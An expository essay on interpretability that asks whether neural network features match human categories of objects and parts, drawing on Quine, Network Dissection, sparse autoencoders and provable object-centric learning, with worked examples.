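# Do neural network features correspond to objects and parts apart from the analyst's own categories?

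## What it would mean for a network to have its own objects and parts

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the program does well on examples, without anyone having to define a wheel or a dog. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, look inside networks for patterns that correspond to such things, usually with an idea of what to look for. The kinds of things, parts and properties they assume to exist before looking make up the *analyst's ontology*. The network may divide the world in the same way, in a different way, or in no definite way. Philosophers recognised the difficulty of telling these cases apart long before there were networks to interpret.

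The best-known version is in *Word and Object*, by the philosopher W. V. Quine (1960). A linguist visits people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist later tries the word out and finds that speakers agree to it when a rabbit is in view and reject it otherwise, so "gavagai" presumably means rabbit. Quine noted that speakers would respond the same way if the word applied to undetached rabbit parts or to brief stages in a rabbit's life, because both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing would not settle which is meant, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one.

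One rabbit has many rabbit parts, so it would help the linguist to ask whether there is one gavagai here or several. To ask that, the linguist also has to translate the local words for "one" and "same". Suppose the phrase that the linguist translates as "is the same as" means "belongs together with". If the linguist points to both ends of a rabbit and asks whether they are the same gavagai, the answer will be yes even if "gavagai" means rabbit part. Quine wrote that the linguist who settles on "rabbit" is "taking for granted that the native is enough like us". In a later passage, which *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes, he spelled out the sensible working rule that the linguist brings to the translation: short words probably refer to enduring, fairly uniform objects that move as a whole against a contrasting background.

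More data of the same kind would not help the linguist. According to *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014), Quine was mainly concerned with candidate meanings that always apply to the same stimuli, so that no further example can separate them. Quine drew the strong conclusion from this that reference itself is indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* lists the argument under the names "inscrutability of reference" and "ontological relativity".

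*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) puts a network in the speaker's place when it compares Quine's linguist to engineers working out what a machine designates. A researcher might find a pattern inside an image network that is active when, and only when, a rabbit is in view. The pattern fits "rabbit". It may also fit "long ears and fur", but the researcher can test that reading with a picture of a rabbit whose ears are hidden, or of a furry toy with long ears. The pattern fits "undetached rabbit parts" as well, and no picture can separate that reading from "rabbit".

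The researcher does have one large advantage over the linguist, being able to read and change every number inside the network. Suppose a later stage of the network appears to keep a count, which rises from one to two when a second rabbit enters the picture but doesn't change when a hidden leg comes into view. That is evidence that the network represents whole animals rather than parts, and the test is about as close as one can get to the linguist's question. It still depends on the researcher's judgement that this stage is counting animals, or counting at all.

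### What researchers measure inside a network

An *activation* is a number that a network computes at an intermediate step while processing an input. Each layer produces a list of *d* such numbers, which can be pictured as a point in *d*-dimensional space. A *unit* is a single neuron or, in many image networks, a single convolutional channel, which applies one small pattern detector at every position in the image.

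A *direction* is a fixed way of weighting the numbers in the list and adding them up. If the activations are (2, 0, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the direction's strength on that input is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A unit is the direction that puts all its weight on one number. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), researchers took up directions largely because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The survey also explains that units have a special status only where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, because there the individual numbers matter to the computation. Elsewhere, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get the same outputs from a network with quite different units.

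A *feature* is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that a researcher takes to stand for something. Researchers commonly look for features with a probe or a dictionary. A *probe* is a small model trained on labels the researcher supplies to read a chosen property off the activations. A *dictionary* is a learned set of directions, usually more of them than the activations have dimensions. Adding together a few of these directions at a time roughly rebuilds each list of activations. Researchers usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels. Someone names each direction, or *dictionary entry*, afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it.

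A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite language models that encode linguistic properties their training task never required. To test for use, researchers perform an *intervention*, which means changing an activation in the middle of a computation to see whether the output changes as an interpretation predicts. If increasing the activation along the supposed rabbit direction makes a classifier label a picture of an empty lawn "rabbit", the direction has at least some influence on that label.

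### The pattern and what it stands for

Researchers use the word "feature" for two different things, which has caused a good deal of confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates them using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the internal pattern that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space, and the *content* is what the pattern represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams's post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of researchers conflating the two. One influential paper on image networks describes early layers as containing "features like edge or curve detectors", which are inside the network, and elsewhere mentions "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs.

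The two uses go with different questions. Someone can find exactly which layer and direction respond to dogs without knowing whether that direction stands for dogs or for fluffy-looking things. Good behavioural evidence that a network distinguishes dogs from other fluffy things doesn't show where in the network, or in what form, it does so.

Correlation alone does not determine which content a vehicle has. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take the reason from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state is active for dogs and occasionally for a horse in bad light. We want to count the response to the horse as a mistake. But the record of when the state was active fits just as well with a state that stands for "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case the response was correct. One family of replies appeals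 to function, holding that a state stands for what the rest of the system depends on it to indicate. On that view, the later layers that use the state matter at least as much as the pictures that activate it. Philosophers have not settled on a theory of content, and interpretability researchers often assume one without saying so.

### Comparing two ways of dividing things up

A *partition* divides a set of inputs or situations into groups, so that a network (or a person) responds in the same way to everything within a group. For example, three colours and three shapes combine to make nine coloured shapes. If the colours are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the shapes likewise, the nine combinations can be set out in a table where each entry is the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by three.

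| | circle (0) | square (1) | triangle (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red (0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| green (1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| blue (2) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, form three groups of three when grouped by colour or by shape. Grouped by both, they form nine groups of one. The nine-way partition is a *refinement* of the colour partition because it only splits the colour groups, and the colour partition is a *coarsening* of the nine-way one. Colour and shape are *cross-cutting* because each splits the other's groups, so neither partition can be obtained from the other by splitting or merging alone. In the same way, a network that separates pugs from beagles refines the category "dog", one that groups dogs with wolves coarsens it, and one that sorts animals by coat texture cuts across it.

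In the table, an item's colour and remainder together determine its shape. For example, a green item with remainder 0 can only be the triangle. The pair "colour and remainder" is therefore a *redescription* of the pair "colour and shape", meaning that each pair can be computed from the other. Yet the remainder alone puts the red circle, the green triangle and the blue square in one group, which no person would pick out as a kind of thing. One network could tell all nine items apart by tracking colour and shape, and another could do so equally well by tracking colour and remainder.

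None of this solves Quine's problem. Sorting every possible picture by whether it contains a rabbit gives the same partition as sorting by whether it contains undetached rabbit parts. So although different partitions show that two descriptions differ, identical partitions don't show that the descriptions are about the same objects.

### Where the analyst's description gets in

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) takes up a warning from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith about what he calls inscription errors. A researcher makes such an error by building an assumption about what exists into the study of a system, then mistaking it for a discovery about the system. This can happen in at least five places in work on neural networks: the labels, the assumed mathematical form of a feature, the choice of data, the variables that an intervention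 tests, and the words that name the result.

Labels are the most obvious way for an analyst's categories to enter the results. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that many methods need predefined concepts and labelled examples, which limits them when nobody knows in advance which visual cues matter. A researcher who supplies labels for wheels, doors and windows will learn how well the network separates those parts. If the network's own categories cut across all three, the only sign will be a low score.

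Every search method assumes a mathematical form for features, so the second entry point remains even without labels. Suppose that, for the coloured shapes, three units in a network mark the colour and three more mark the remainder, and a researcher trains a linear probe to pick out circles. The probe adds a score for the colour to a score for the remainder and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Among the red items, the circle has remainder 0 and the square has remainder 1, so the probe must give remainder 0 a higher score than remainder 1. Among the green items, the circle has remainder 1 and the triangle has remainder 0, so it must give remainder 1 the higher score. It can't do both, so it fails even though the activations determine the shape completely. A slightly larger probe would succeed, so what the researcher reports about "shape" in this network depends on the kind of probe.

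Dictionaries have a form of the same problem. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed that each common type of sparse autoencoder has a built-in assumption about how concepts are laid out, for instance that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, or that all concepts take up the same number of dimensions. In their experiments, on toy data and on activations from real models, the autoencoders missed concepts that broke their assumptions. Some real concepts probably do break them, since earlier work that the paper cites found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

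The choice of data limits what any method can separate. If the collection held only red circles, green squares and blue triangles, colour and shape would divide it in the same way, and no analysis could separate them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a more realistic example in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, the method recovers some mixture of them and neither one separately. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. In such cases, a whole class of explanations fits the evidence equally well. Researchers use the term *identifiability* when only one explanation fits, apart from harmless changes such as reordering.

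Interventions give stronger evidence, but the researcher decides which variable to change, what to replace it with and which output to measure. An experimenter who tests only colour and shape will not find out that the network separately represents whatever those two leave out. Hu and colleagues point out that results can also vary with the replacement and the output chosen. They add that a single effect usually fits several accounts of what a component does, partly because other components may compensate for the damage.

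Finally, people choose the names of features, such as "borzoi detector", an example from Barez and colleagues, and a name can sound convincing for poor reasons. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatically written descriptions of features can score well even on random structure. Pafla and colleagues discuss a study by the AI company Anthropic of how a language model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The Anthropic researchers grouped many small features by hand into "supernodes" with names like "say a capital". Pafla and colleagues think the explanation depends on these human categories. That seems fair about where the borders of the groups lie, but the researchers also checked their account by intervening on the model, so the groups are not arbitrary. The checks are evidence that a group affects the answer, but they don't settle whether the group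 is a single thing for the model.

### Three positions

Some researchers hold that a network has one right set of features, which a good enough method would find. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be disentangled into anything simpler. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the intuition behind this view, which is that cat and car seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be only a mixture of two features.

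Williams and colleagues doubt that any such privileged set exists. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true level. On this view, researchers should likewise choose a decomposition for a purpose, such as predicting or controlling a network's behaviour, so two different decompositions of the same network can both be good.

Others expect good models to converge on shared concepts. The strongest statement of this view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). Landau and Keren describe it as the claim that larger and better models come to organise their inputs alike because they all approximate one underlying reality. If the idea extended to people, a researcher would have some reason to expect familiar objects inside a capable network, since people and networks have learned from the same world.

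## Image classifiers whose units were matched to a fixed list of labels

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into categories such as "kitchen" or "beagle". By the mid-2010s researchers had found single units in image networks that responded to recognisable things, such as a unit for table lamps in a network trained only to tell places apart. They usually found these units by looking at the pictures that activated each one most and judging what those pictures had in common. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced that judgement with a score that a computer could calculate for every unit. The score compares each unit with a fixed list of labels, which makes the analyst's categories unusually easy to see.

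### Scoring a unit against the list

The list came from Broden, a collection of pictures that the researchers assembled from five existing data sets. Most of the pictures came with outlines showing which pixels belong to which thing. Broden has 1,197 labels, each an English word, for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have more than one label, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged labels that differed only in position, so there is no separate label for "left leg". The best available match for a unit that responded only to left legs would be "leg", which would not fit it very well.

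A convolutional unit computes one activation for each position in a picture. Bau and colleagues gave each unit its own threshold, which only 0.5% of its activations across the whole collection exceed. They enlarged the grid of activations to the size of the picture and took everything above the threshold as the unit's region. The score for a unit and a label is the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

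IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Here M is the unit's region in a picture, L is the labelled region, and the vertical bars mean the number of pixels. The sums run over all pictures that have some label of the same category. An IoU of 1 means the unit's region always matches the labelled region exactly, and an IoU of 0 means the two never overlap.

Suppose that three small pictures, measured in squares, all contain cars, and that we want to score one unit against "wheel".

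| Picture | Unit's region | Wheels | Overlap | Covered by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The IoU for "wheel" is 5/20, or 0.25. If the cars cover 60 squares and the unit's whole region lies on them, the IoU for "car" is 10/60, or about 0.17. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a label if the IoU was above 0.04, so this unit passes for both labels. They kept only the label with the higher score, so they would record the unit as a wheel detector, although half of its region lies off the wheels and all of it lies on cars.

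A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each overlaps the other. The researchers reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The activation threshold limits a unit's region to about 0.5% of the collection, so a label that covers far more than that can't score highly, however closely the unit follows it.

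### Which labels fitted

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked the labels with people. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* gives the results by category for a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained on 205 kinds of place. Raters wrote short descriptions of each unit from the picture patches that activated it most, and a further check removed descriptions that didn't fit. Units that still had a description counted as interpretable. Raters then saw the Network Dissection label for each of these units, without knowing where it came from, and said whether it described most of the patches.

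| Type of description | Units in layer 1 | Units in layer 5 | Network Dissection labels accepted in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 2 | 114 | 75% |
| Part | 0 | 16 | 75% |
| Scene | 0 | 21 | 86% |
| Texture | 19 | 23 | 39% |
| Material | 0 | 8 | 75% |
| Colour | 36 | 12 | 67% |
| All interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 194 of 256 | 71% |

People could describe about three quarters of the units in the last convolutional layer, mostly as objects. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels for that layer, compared with 91% of the descriptions written by other people. Most of the automatic labels for textures were wrong.

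In one disagreement, people described a unit as responding to windows, while its best label was "chequered". In another, the best label was "crosswalk", but people saw only horizontal lines. Other units had labels that were roughly right but didn't match the exact range of things the units responded to. One unit in GoogLeNet, another classifier of the period, had an IoU of 0.152 for "dog" but also responded to horses, so its category is broader than "dog". A second GoogLeNet unit had an IoU of 0.144 for "airplane" and responded to jets and white ellipsoids, a grouping that probably includes some things that aren't airplanes and excludes some that are. Both scores are several times the cut-off.

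The training task also affected the matches. A version of AlexNet trained to add colour to greyscale pictures had almost no colour units, presumably because its input never contained colour. Networks trained to recognise places had more object units than networks trained to recognise objects. Bau and colleagues suggested that detecting objects helps a network recognise places because a scene contains many objects.

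### Rotating the activations

With a long list of labels and a lenient cut-off, almost anything could match some label. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each of the 256 units with a mixture of all of them.

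Suppose one unit has activation w, which is high for wheels, and another has activation g, which is high for grass. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (w + g)/√2 and (g − w)/√2. The rotation loses no information, because w and g can be computed from the new pair, but neither mixture is a good match for "wheel" or "grass".

After a random rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer distinct labels. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the number of matched labels fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a network on rotated activations. The retrained network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when the upper layers were retrained on the original activations. The rotated layer was therefore about as useful for the task, even though it matched far fewer labels.

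The same list and cut-off produced far fewer matches for random directions than for units, which is good evidence that the units' matches were not an accident of the long list. Training had aligned individual units with things that people have words for. But random directions are a weak comparison, and more carefully chosen directions might do better than units. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports experiments in which 560 people picked which of two pictures belonged with a set of examples. They did better when the examples came from directions in a learned dictionary than when they came from single units, especially in the deepest layers. Zeroing a dictionary direction also lowered the classifier's score more than zeroing a unit.

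The result also depends on the network's design. Units have a special status only where a network applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately, as AlexNet does. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) reran the rotation test on ResNet-50, a later classifier, and again found fewer matches after rotation. Rotation did not reduce the matches in a modified ResNet-50 or a network called ConvNeXt, neither of which applies such a function at the point they tested.

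A match also doesn't show that the network uses a unit in the way its label suggests. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part has to be active for instances of the concept, and removing it has to change whatever the concept contributes to the predictions. IoU is relevant only to the first condition. Freiesleben concludes that units often meet the first condition weakly and fail the second.

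### The search for parts

Another group of computer-vision researchers looked specifically for parts. They used 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, such as a car's wheel or a horse's torso, from PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs with outlines of parts. Their network was an AlexNet trained to detect objects. They made the test as easy as they could by showing the network only the area around each object, training a small model to adjust each unit's region to the shape of the part, and searching for the best combination of units for each part.

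Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts had a good detector. The researchers measured this by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most examples with few false alarms, and used 30% as the threshold. Average precision was 72% for horse torsos and 64% for bicycle wheels, but below 3% for human feet. It was highest for large parts and parts that help to identify the object. Seventy-one parts passed a looser test, which required the units to find half of the examples and ignored false alarms. The share of parts that the network could be said to detect was therefore about a third or two thirds, depending on whether false alarms count.

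The researchers then started from the units instead, and for each unit and each kind of object, a judge looked at the ten strongest responses and said whether at least seven showed the same thing. On average, 7% of the units responded consistently to a part and 3% to a background such as grass. Another 10% responded to something else the judge could describe. Some of these were colours, and others were pieces or groupings of parts, such as the area between a dog's eyes and nose, a bird's legs together with its beak, or the top of a train with the sky behind it. The judges also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part leaves out, including bellies, backs and the grilles of cars. They found no consistent theme in roughly 78% of cases.

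### Units with no match

A unit that matches no label may respond to nothing in particular, or it may track something missing from the list. A low score doesn't distinguish between the two. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit for a concept absent from Broden would score badly.

In the parts study, the researchers also switched units off to see which ones mattered. For any one kind of object, only about 9 of the 256 units had a clear effect on the classifier's score. The average score was 69.2 with all units on. It fell by 48.6 points when those few were switched off, and by 28.8 when all the others were. Of the units that mattered, 40% responded to parts and 30% to other describable things, mostly pieces or groupings of parts. The judges found no theme for 18% of them. So most of the units without a theme did little for a given kind of object, but a few were among those that affected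 its score most.

One unit responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. The researchers thought it might be responding to a more general property that people don't notice. All three parts touch the ground, so "what a thing stands on" would fit. But such a category is easy to think of after seeing the examples, and the unit may respond to several unrelated shapes.

In other cases the missing label is ordinary. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, labelled the units of a ResNet-50 from a list of concepts and found some that contributed to the category "ox" but matched no concept on the list. One of these units responded to palm trees and another to watermarks, which were both common in the photographs of oxen but missing from the list.

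### Longer lists and free descriptions

Network Dissection could give each unit only one concept from a labelled data set, as *CoSy* (2024) describes. Later methods relax this restriction in several ways. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user type in any concepts. A second network outlines those concepts in the pictures, and a search finds the logical formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", that has the highest IoU. The user can then add or remove concepts and run the search again. This method doesn't need human outlines, but the user still supplies the list of concepts.

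La Rosa and Gilpin allowed up to three concepts in each formula, but the group containing the red circle, the green triangle and the blue square in the table of coloured shapes takes six: "(red AND circle) OR (green AND triangle) OR (blue AND square)". In their test on 512 units, the formulas for the strongest activations had an average IoU of 0.079, slightly better than the 0.070 they got with human outlines. In both cases, the region that a formula described and the region where the unit was active mostly did not coincide.

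Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, go further and have a language model suggest the labels. Their method starts with ten category names from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Five are those that activate the unit most, and five are random. In each round, the language model proposes a new concept based on the scores so far, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes its score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best candidates. For one unit, the method started with "pool table", then found that "weightlifting" produced a stronger response, and suggested "physical exercise" as the broader concept. On average, 25% of the concepts it found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

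That would cover palm trees and watermarks. It would not help much with a category that has no short phrase, because the language model has to put the concept into words and the image generator has to be able to draw it. Zaigrajew and colleagues also score a concept by how strongly it activates the unit, so a unit could be labelled "dog" even if it responds only a little less strongly to horses. The label alone would not show where the unit's category ends.

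### What people recognise in newer models

A label can also score well even when people can't recognise the feature in a new picture. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this directly with 377 people and six vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Two had learned from labelled categories. The other four (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images, with or without captions, and serve as a starting point for many tasks. The researchers used entries from dictionaries learned without labels instead of single units, and chose the entries that mattered most for classifying a shared set of ImageNet pictures.

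For each entry, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the entry to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the entry in a sentence. A separate model scored how well each description fit the photographs, and the researchers measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

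The larger supervised model, which was similar in size to the four foundation models, did better than all of them on both tasks. Its median score on the clicking task was 86, where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100. CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. People also agreed more about what the supervised model's features were. They felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although it came last on both clicking and agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed features that work well but are hard for people to understand. Another possible reason is that a supervised model learns from categories that people chose, which would make its features more likely to resemble human ones.

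How well a model classified or segmented images did not predict how well people understood its features. The best predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature's activation was concentrated in a small area. Locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score and 0.99 with the fit of the descriptions, probably because people can look directly at a small active area but have to guess what active areas spread across a picture share. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2. With only six models, though, locality is hard to separate from other differences between them. Models whose broad similarity judgements were closer to people's also tended to have more recognisable features.

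A model might have scored badly because its dictionary was poor. When the researchers trained a second dictionary for each model from a different random start, between 50% and 84% of the original entries had a close counterpart in it. Counting only those entries changed no model's score by more than about three points, and both supervised models still did better than all four foundation models on the clicking task.

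## Synthetic scenes in which objects can be recovered without labels

Network Dissection takes a trained network and compares its units with a list of labels. *Object-centric learning* instead builds a network that must describe each picture in several separate pieces, called *slots*, and trains it without labels. Researchers then examine what each slot represents. A slot is a short list of numbers meant to describe one object. Much of this work uses synthetic scenes, such as computer-drawn cubes and spheres on a plain floor, because researchers know exactly which objects those scenes contain.

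### How Slot Attention fills its slots

The standard method is Slot Attention, introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020). A convolutional network first turns the picture into a grid with a list of activations at each position. Slot Attention then divides the positions among a fixed number of slots, which start with random contents. At each position, it scores how well the activations match each slot and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the shares are e²/(e² + 1) and 1/(e² + 1), or about 0.88 and 0.12. A slot can therefore gain a larger share of a position only if the other slots' combined share shrinks. Each slot then updates its contents from the average of the positions, weighted by its shares, and the process repeats, usually three times.

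A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then combines the results into one image. Training reduces the difference between that image and the original, and uses no labels.

Locatello and colleagues left out the background and compared the masks with the true objects using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0% for a random grouping of pixels and 100% for a perfect match. The average was 98.8% on scenes of up to six cubes, spheres and cylinders, and 91.3% on scenes of flat coloured shapes. On a third data set it was 99.5%, excluding the one training run out of five in which the model cut the pictures into stripes.

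The analyst sets the number of slots. The researchers used seven slots for scenes with up to six objects, six for up to five objects, and four for three objects. Spare slots mostly stayed empty, and training with eleven slots instead of seven harmed results only slightly, so a rough upper limit was enough for these scenes. But the researchers wrote that Slot Attention "does not know about objects per-se". It could just as well group pixels by colour or location, and it depends on the training task to favour objects. The striped run is an example, although its reconstruction error was high enough to identify it without labels.

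### Why pictures alone do not settle the factors

A drawing program makes each synthetic picture from a few numbers, such as an object's position and size. To anyone who sees only the pictures, these numbers are *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that explain the observations. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that a network cannot learn to find them from the pictures alone, however many pictures it is trained on, without assumptions about both the model and the data.

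Suppose a program draws discs from two numbers, *a* for position and *b* for size, and picks each one independently from a standard bell curve. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

This is the same rotation that turned the wheel and grass units into mixtures. The new numbers, *u* and *v*, also follow independent standard bell curves, since each has variance 1 and their covariance is half the difference between the variances of *b* and *a*, which is zero. A second program could therefore pick *u* and *v*, compute a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, and draw the disc, although changing *u* alone would both move and resize it. Both programs produce the same pictures equally often, so no method can identify the true pair of variables from the pictures alone.

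The proof extends this to any set of independent continuous variables by transforming each one to follow a bell curve, rotating them together, and reversing the transformation. Infinitely many rotations work, so infinitely many alternative sets of variables fit the data equally well.

The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They added that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit.

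### Two assumptions about how scenes are drawn

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, found such a structure in the way objects affect pixels. They describe a scene of K objects by z = (z₁, …, z_K), where each slot z_k holds M numbers. A function f draws the picture, x = f(z). They assume that f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the picture determines all the numbers. The pixels that slot k affects are those that respond to a small change in its contents:

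I_k(z) = {n : ∂f_n/∂z_k (z) ≠ 0}

*Compositionality* means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. In symbols, I_j(z) ∩ I_k(z) = ∅ whenever j ≠ k. A pixel can depend on different slots in different scenes, because objects move.

Compositionality prevents two slots from drawing the same object, but one slot could still hold a cup and a spoon at opposite ends of a table. The second assumption, *irreducibility*, rules this out. For a group of pixels S, let r(S) be the number of independent ways in which small changes to the latent variables can alter those pixels. (Formally, r(S) is the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in S with respect to the latent variables.) An object is irreducible if, in every scene and for every division of its pixels into two groups S₁ and S₂,

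r(S₁ ∪ S₂) < r(S₁) + r(S₂).

If the two sides are equal, the groups share no information and count as independent, though they may still be statistically dependent. Brady and colleagues point out that a coffee cup makes a table more likely to be present, although the two are separate objects. A method based on correlation might merge them, but the rank test does not, because the cup can still change without the table.

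### When a two-part figure is one object

Suppose a figure with a round head and a square body can move left and right. Its three latent variables are its position, the shade of its head and the shade of its body. Small changes in these variables can alter the head's pixels in two independent ways, by shifting them or by changing their shade, and the same is true of the body. But a shift moves both parts, so together they can vary in only three independent ways. Since 3 is less than 2 + 2, the division into head and body satisfies the condition. Every other division does too, as long as each part covers several pixels that respond differently to position and shade. The figure therefore counts as one object, even though its parts have their own shades.

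If the head and the body can instead slide separately, each can vary in two ways and together they can vary in four. Since 4 equals 2 + 2, the figure is two objects, even in a picture where the head happens to sit exactly on the body.

| Latent variables besides the two shades | r(head) | r(body) | r(both) | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared position | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A position for each part | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
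| Average position and gap between the parts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The last row describes the same figure as the row above it, but with the average position and the gap as variables. There are still two objects under the theory, even though each of these variables affects both parts, because an invertible change of variables leaves the ranks unchanged. The count therefore depends on how the figure can vary, not on which equivalent set of variables the analyst chooses.

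By the same test, an arm that swings from the shoulder is part of a person because it goes wherever the body goes, while a hat that can turn up anywhere is a separate object. What counts as a part also depends on the range of scenes. A wheel is part of a car if every car has its wheels on, but if the scenes also include detached wheels that can lie anywhere, each wheel needs its own position, and the theory counts it as a separate object even when it is attached to a car. The criterion doesn't solve Quine's problem, since a slot that holds a whole rabbit also holds all of its undetached parts.

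### What the network recovers

Suppose f satisfies both assumptions. A network's encoder turns each picture into K slots of M numbers, and its decoder turns the slots back into a picture. Brady and colleagues proved that if the encoder is smooth and the decoder is its smooth, compositional inverse, then each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one true slot, with the same pairing in every scene. The objects can be related in any way, as long as every combination of values is possible.

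The network therefore recovers which information belongs together, but not a particular order of the slots or a particular way of encoding the information within each one. Position and shade can still be mixed within a slot, as they were for the disc, instead of appearing as separate numbers.

The proof relies on r(S) being the same for the true drawing function and the learned decoder, because an invertible change of variables connects them. Suppose a network put the head of the one-object figure in one slot and the body in another. Its decoder is compositional, so the head and body would vary independently, in 2 + 2 = 4 ways together. They actually vary in only three, which is a contradiction. One slot also couldn't hold this whole figure and a piece of another, because that would take more than the slot's three numbers. The general proof combines these two arguments.

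The second argument requires the learned slots to be no larger than the true ones. Most object-centric networks have larger slots, so the theorem does not hold for them in this form.

### Tests with known objects

The first experiments used lists of numbers instead of pictures. Brady and colleagues generated two, three or five slots of three numbers each, passed every slot through the same small random network to get 20 outputs, and put the outputs side by side. They then trained 180 models to minimise the reconstruction error plus a multiple of a penalty:

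C = Σₙ Σ_{j<k} ‖∂f̂ₙ/∂z_j‖ · ‖∂f̂ₙ/∂z_k‖

Here f̂ is the learned decoder, and each product is zero unless output n depends on both slots. The penalty is zero everywhere only if the decoder is compositional. The researchers scored recovery by how well the matching learned slot predicted each true slot, minus how much information the learned slot also contained about another object. Models with low reconstruction error and a low penalty recovered the true slots, and models with a high value for either did worse. The pattern was similar when the latent variables depended on each other.

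The second set of experiments used pictures of two to four flat shapes and three existing kinds of model, including Slot Attention. These models were not trained to reduce the penalty, but it fell during training anyway. Models with a lower penalty and lower reconstruction error tended to recover the objects better. This is only a correlation on one simple data set, but it suggests that the theory partly explains why these models work.

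Each slot in these models had 16 numbers for an object with five properties, and the slots also contained some information about other objects. The decoder presumably ignored this extra information when drawing. A slot with a clean mask can therefore still contain information about more than one object, which a researcher looking only at masks would miss.

### Shadows, reflections and nested parts

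Ordinary scenes often violate compositionality because some pixels depend on two objects. Brady and colleagues cite reflections, translucent objects, and the borders where one object covers another. Invertibility also fails when one object completely hides another, because the picture no longer shows where the hidden object is.

A cup's shadow on a blank floor moves with the cup, and no other slot affects its pixels, so the theory counts the shadow as part of the cup. If the shadow falls on a book whose colour can vary, both the cup and the book affect those pixels, and the theorem does not apply. A movable lamp is a bigger problem because it can affect every object's pixels.

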